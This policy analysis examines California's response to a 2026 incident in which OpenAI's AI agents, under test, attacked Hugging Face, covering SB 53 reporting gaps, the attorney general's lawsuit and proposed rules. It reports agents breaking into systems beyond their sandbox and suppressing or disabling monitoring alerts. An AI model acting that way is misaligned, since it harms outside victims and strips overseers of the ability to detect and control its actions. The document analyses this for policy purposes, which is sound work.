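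OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July. It had little reason to expect the attack to stay secret, since Hugging Face already knew about it. In August, OpenAI staff revealed more at a security conference, and the company later published a technical report and commissioned an independent one.

None of this came from an incident report under SB 53. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho 2026, Mission Local) reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". The law mostly covers incidents that have already caused serious harm. Senator Scott Wiener said Governor Newsom should have accepted his earlier bill.

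A lower threshold would not have produced an earlier warning in this case, because a developer's 15 days to report start when it discovers the incident, and OpenAI learned of this one from the victim. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, Johnson (2026) cites testimony to Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing, or on instructions telling the models how to behave. If that monitoring fails, the developer has nothing to report until someone else finds the incident.

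Victims can also report incidents to the state, since the reporting portal is open to the public as well as developers, according to the Cal OES web page that links to it, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Hugging Face could therefore have told the office before OpenAI knew anything, but there is no public information on whether it did.

### What the state may already have known

SB 53 had been in force for more than six months when the attack happened. If OpenAI followed the law's default schedule, it would have sent the state two confidential summaries of the risks from using its models internally. Snow's testimony settles only whether the attack met the threshold for an incident report. It leaves open whether any such summaries usefully described the danger of testing models with strong hacking skills, and whether officials read them.

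The attack therefore doesn't show that the confidential filings failed. OpenAI might have been less careful without them, and no similar developer was exempt from filing, so there is no comparison to test this. It also isn't clear that the summaries had to cover this test. They concern catastrophic risks from internal use, and a company may not regard a short experiment on an unfinished model as internal use.

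OpenAI's public framework left a similar gap. The company states that its risk assessment covers models it has released and, "in some cases," internal ones that might get around human oversight. Someone reading the framework in May could have noticed that experimental models received less attention, but could not have learned how secure the testing environment was. Knowing a model's risk tier would not have made that environment more secure.

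### More incidents and a subpoena

In mid-September OpenAI disclosed six more cases of what it called unexpected or concerning behaviour, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation the same month. Around the start of October he subpoenaed OpenAI for more information about the security of its models, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

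Early in October OpenAI also reported that agents it was using internally had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. A month later it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that both appear in the lawsuit. The agents' behavior looks closer than the Hugging Face attack to SB 53's category for models that deceive their developers, but OpenAI would have had to report it only if it also materially increased catastrophic risk. Any report OpenAI did file was confidential.

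California says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). By mid-September OpenAI had announced the attack and the six other cases, seven incidents in total. If those seven are among the 80, the public had heard about fewer than one in ten. The comparison is rough, because some of the 80 may have happened later and many may have been too minor to announce publicly.

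The larger number came from an investigation that California Attorney General Bonta began after a public incident. He had legal powers that journalists and watchdogs lack. Even so, his office complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It alleges that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. The dispute shows how hard it can be to reconstruct incidents later if the law did not require the company to report them at the time.

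### A lawsuit under older laws

California sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, not under SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and the public nuisance law covers activities that endanger the public.

In its deception claim, the state says OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in environments secure enough to contain them. It alleges that OpenAI instead removed safeguards during experiments, broke its internal policies and continued despite evidence that its security was inadequate. The complaint also quotes a warning by current and former OpenAI employees that rapid progress could lead to an irreversible loss of control. No court has ruled on these allegations.

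This shows how public statements can become evidence after a harm, but it only partly supports mandated disclosure. The state describes nearly a decade of warnings and assurances, most of them made before SB 53. OpenAI made many of these statements voluntarily, and a company that expects its statements to be used against it in court can say less. A legal duty to publish a framework at least requires it to say something. OpenAI's framework, for example, lists sandboxing (running a model in an isolated environment) among its protections against misuse by insiders.

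The nuisance claim does not require a false statement, so the state can argue that OpenAI's testing endangered the public even if every document OpenAI published was accurate.

Older laws may also suit the state better than SB 53, whose ban on misleading statements concerns catastrophic risk. The state's own emergency office had said that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The older laws also offer different remedies. The attorney general wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works, give up profits from the practices he considers risky, and restore money that others lost. He also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). SB 53's maximum for one violation equals 400 such penalties, so the court order matters more unless the judge counts a very large number of violations.

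OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It said it had published detailed reports on the July attack, notified the organisations affected, strengthened the safeguards on its research systems and created a process for identifying and disclosing further cases. It also said it would continue to engage constructively with the attorney general's office, as it had so far, but the state's account of the subpoenas conflicts with its claim of past cooperation. The case was still at an early stage at the start of December.

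### What changed at OpenAI

After July, OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls, and said the new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). If that is accurate, this is the clearest change in conduct in either episode.

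OpenAI's pause is hard to attribute to a disclosure law. The company paused the work after concluding that Astra had reached a critical level of hacking ability, and it had just seen its models attack another company. The state alleges that agents had also broken into critical parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure. A published framework may have made it harder to continue as before, but bad publicity, the prospect of lawsuits and concern about its own systems would have given OpenAI good reasons to stop without one.

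In August OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. It wanted the law to make developers watch for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computer systems, while training and testing new models, and meet stronger cybersecurity standards throughout development. Both requests address the main weakness the attack exposed, since OpenAI could not report what it had failed to notice. The changes may also benefit OpenAI commercially. Darren Kimura, the chief executive of another company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that competitors might find the extra costs harder to absorb.

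### California's November proposals

Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety rules in September, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The state published the recommendations on 18 November, two days after the lawsuit. They would expand incident reporting, require independent testing while companies train, develop and deploy their models, and have the state set minimum standards for all AI companies. Companies would also need verified plans for containing and shutting down a dangerous model. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) adds that the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

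One of Gallagher's objections to relying on auditors is that a company's own framework may give them little to check. State standards would answer that objection, but Dean Ball, a policy writer whom Gallagher cites, thinks SB 53's flexibility is a strength because the technology changes so fast. As a compromise, the government could set the goals and license private bodies to work out the technical methods. Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote a proposal of this kind, was one of the four experts who advised the state.

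Independent testers might have found the weaknesses in OpenAI's testing environment before July if the rules had let them examine it as well as the models. The shutdown power would have helped less, because officials can't order a company to stop an attack that neither they nor the company knows about, and Hugging Face had ended this one before OpenAI understood what had happened.

The recommendations are not law. Xavier Becerra, who will succeed Newsom as governor in January 2027, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Legislators must decide who may read the additional incident reports. If the reports are confidential, officials may learn about more attacks, but watchdogs and other companies will still depend on the developer or the victim to tell them.
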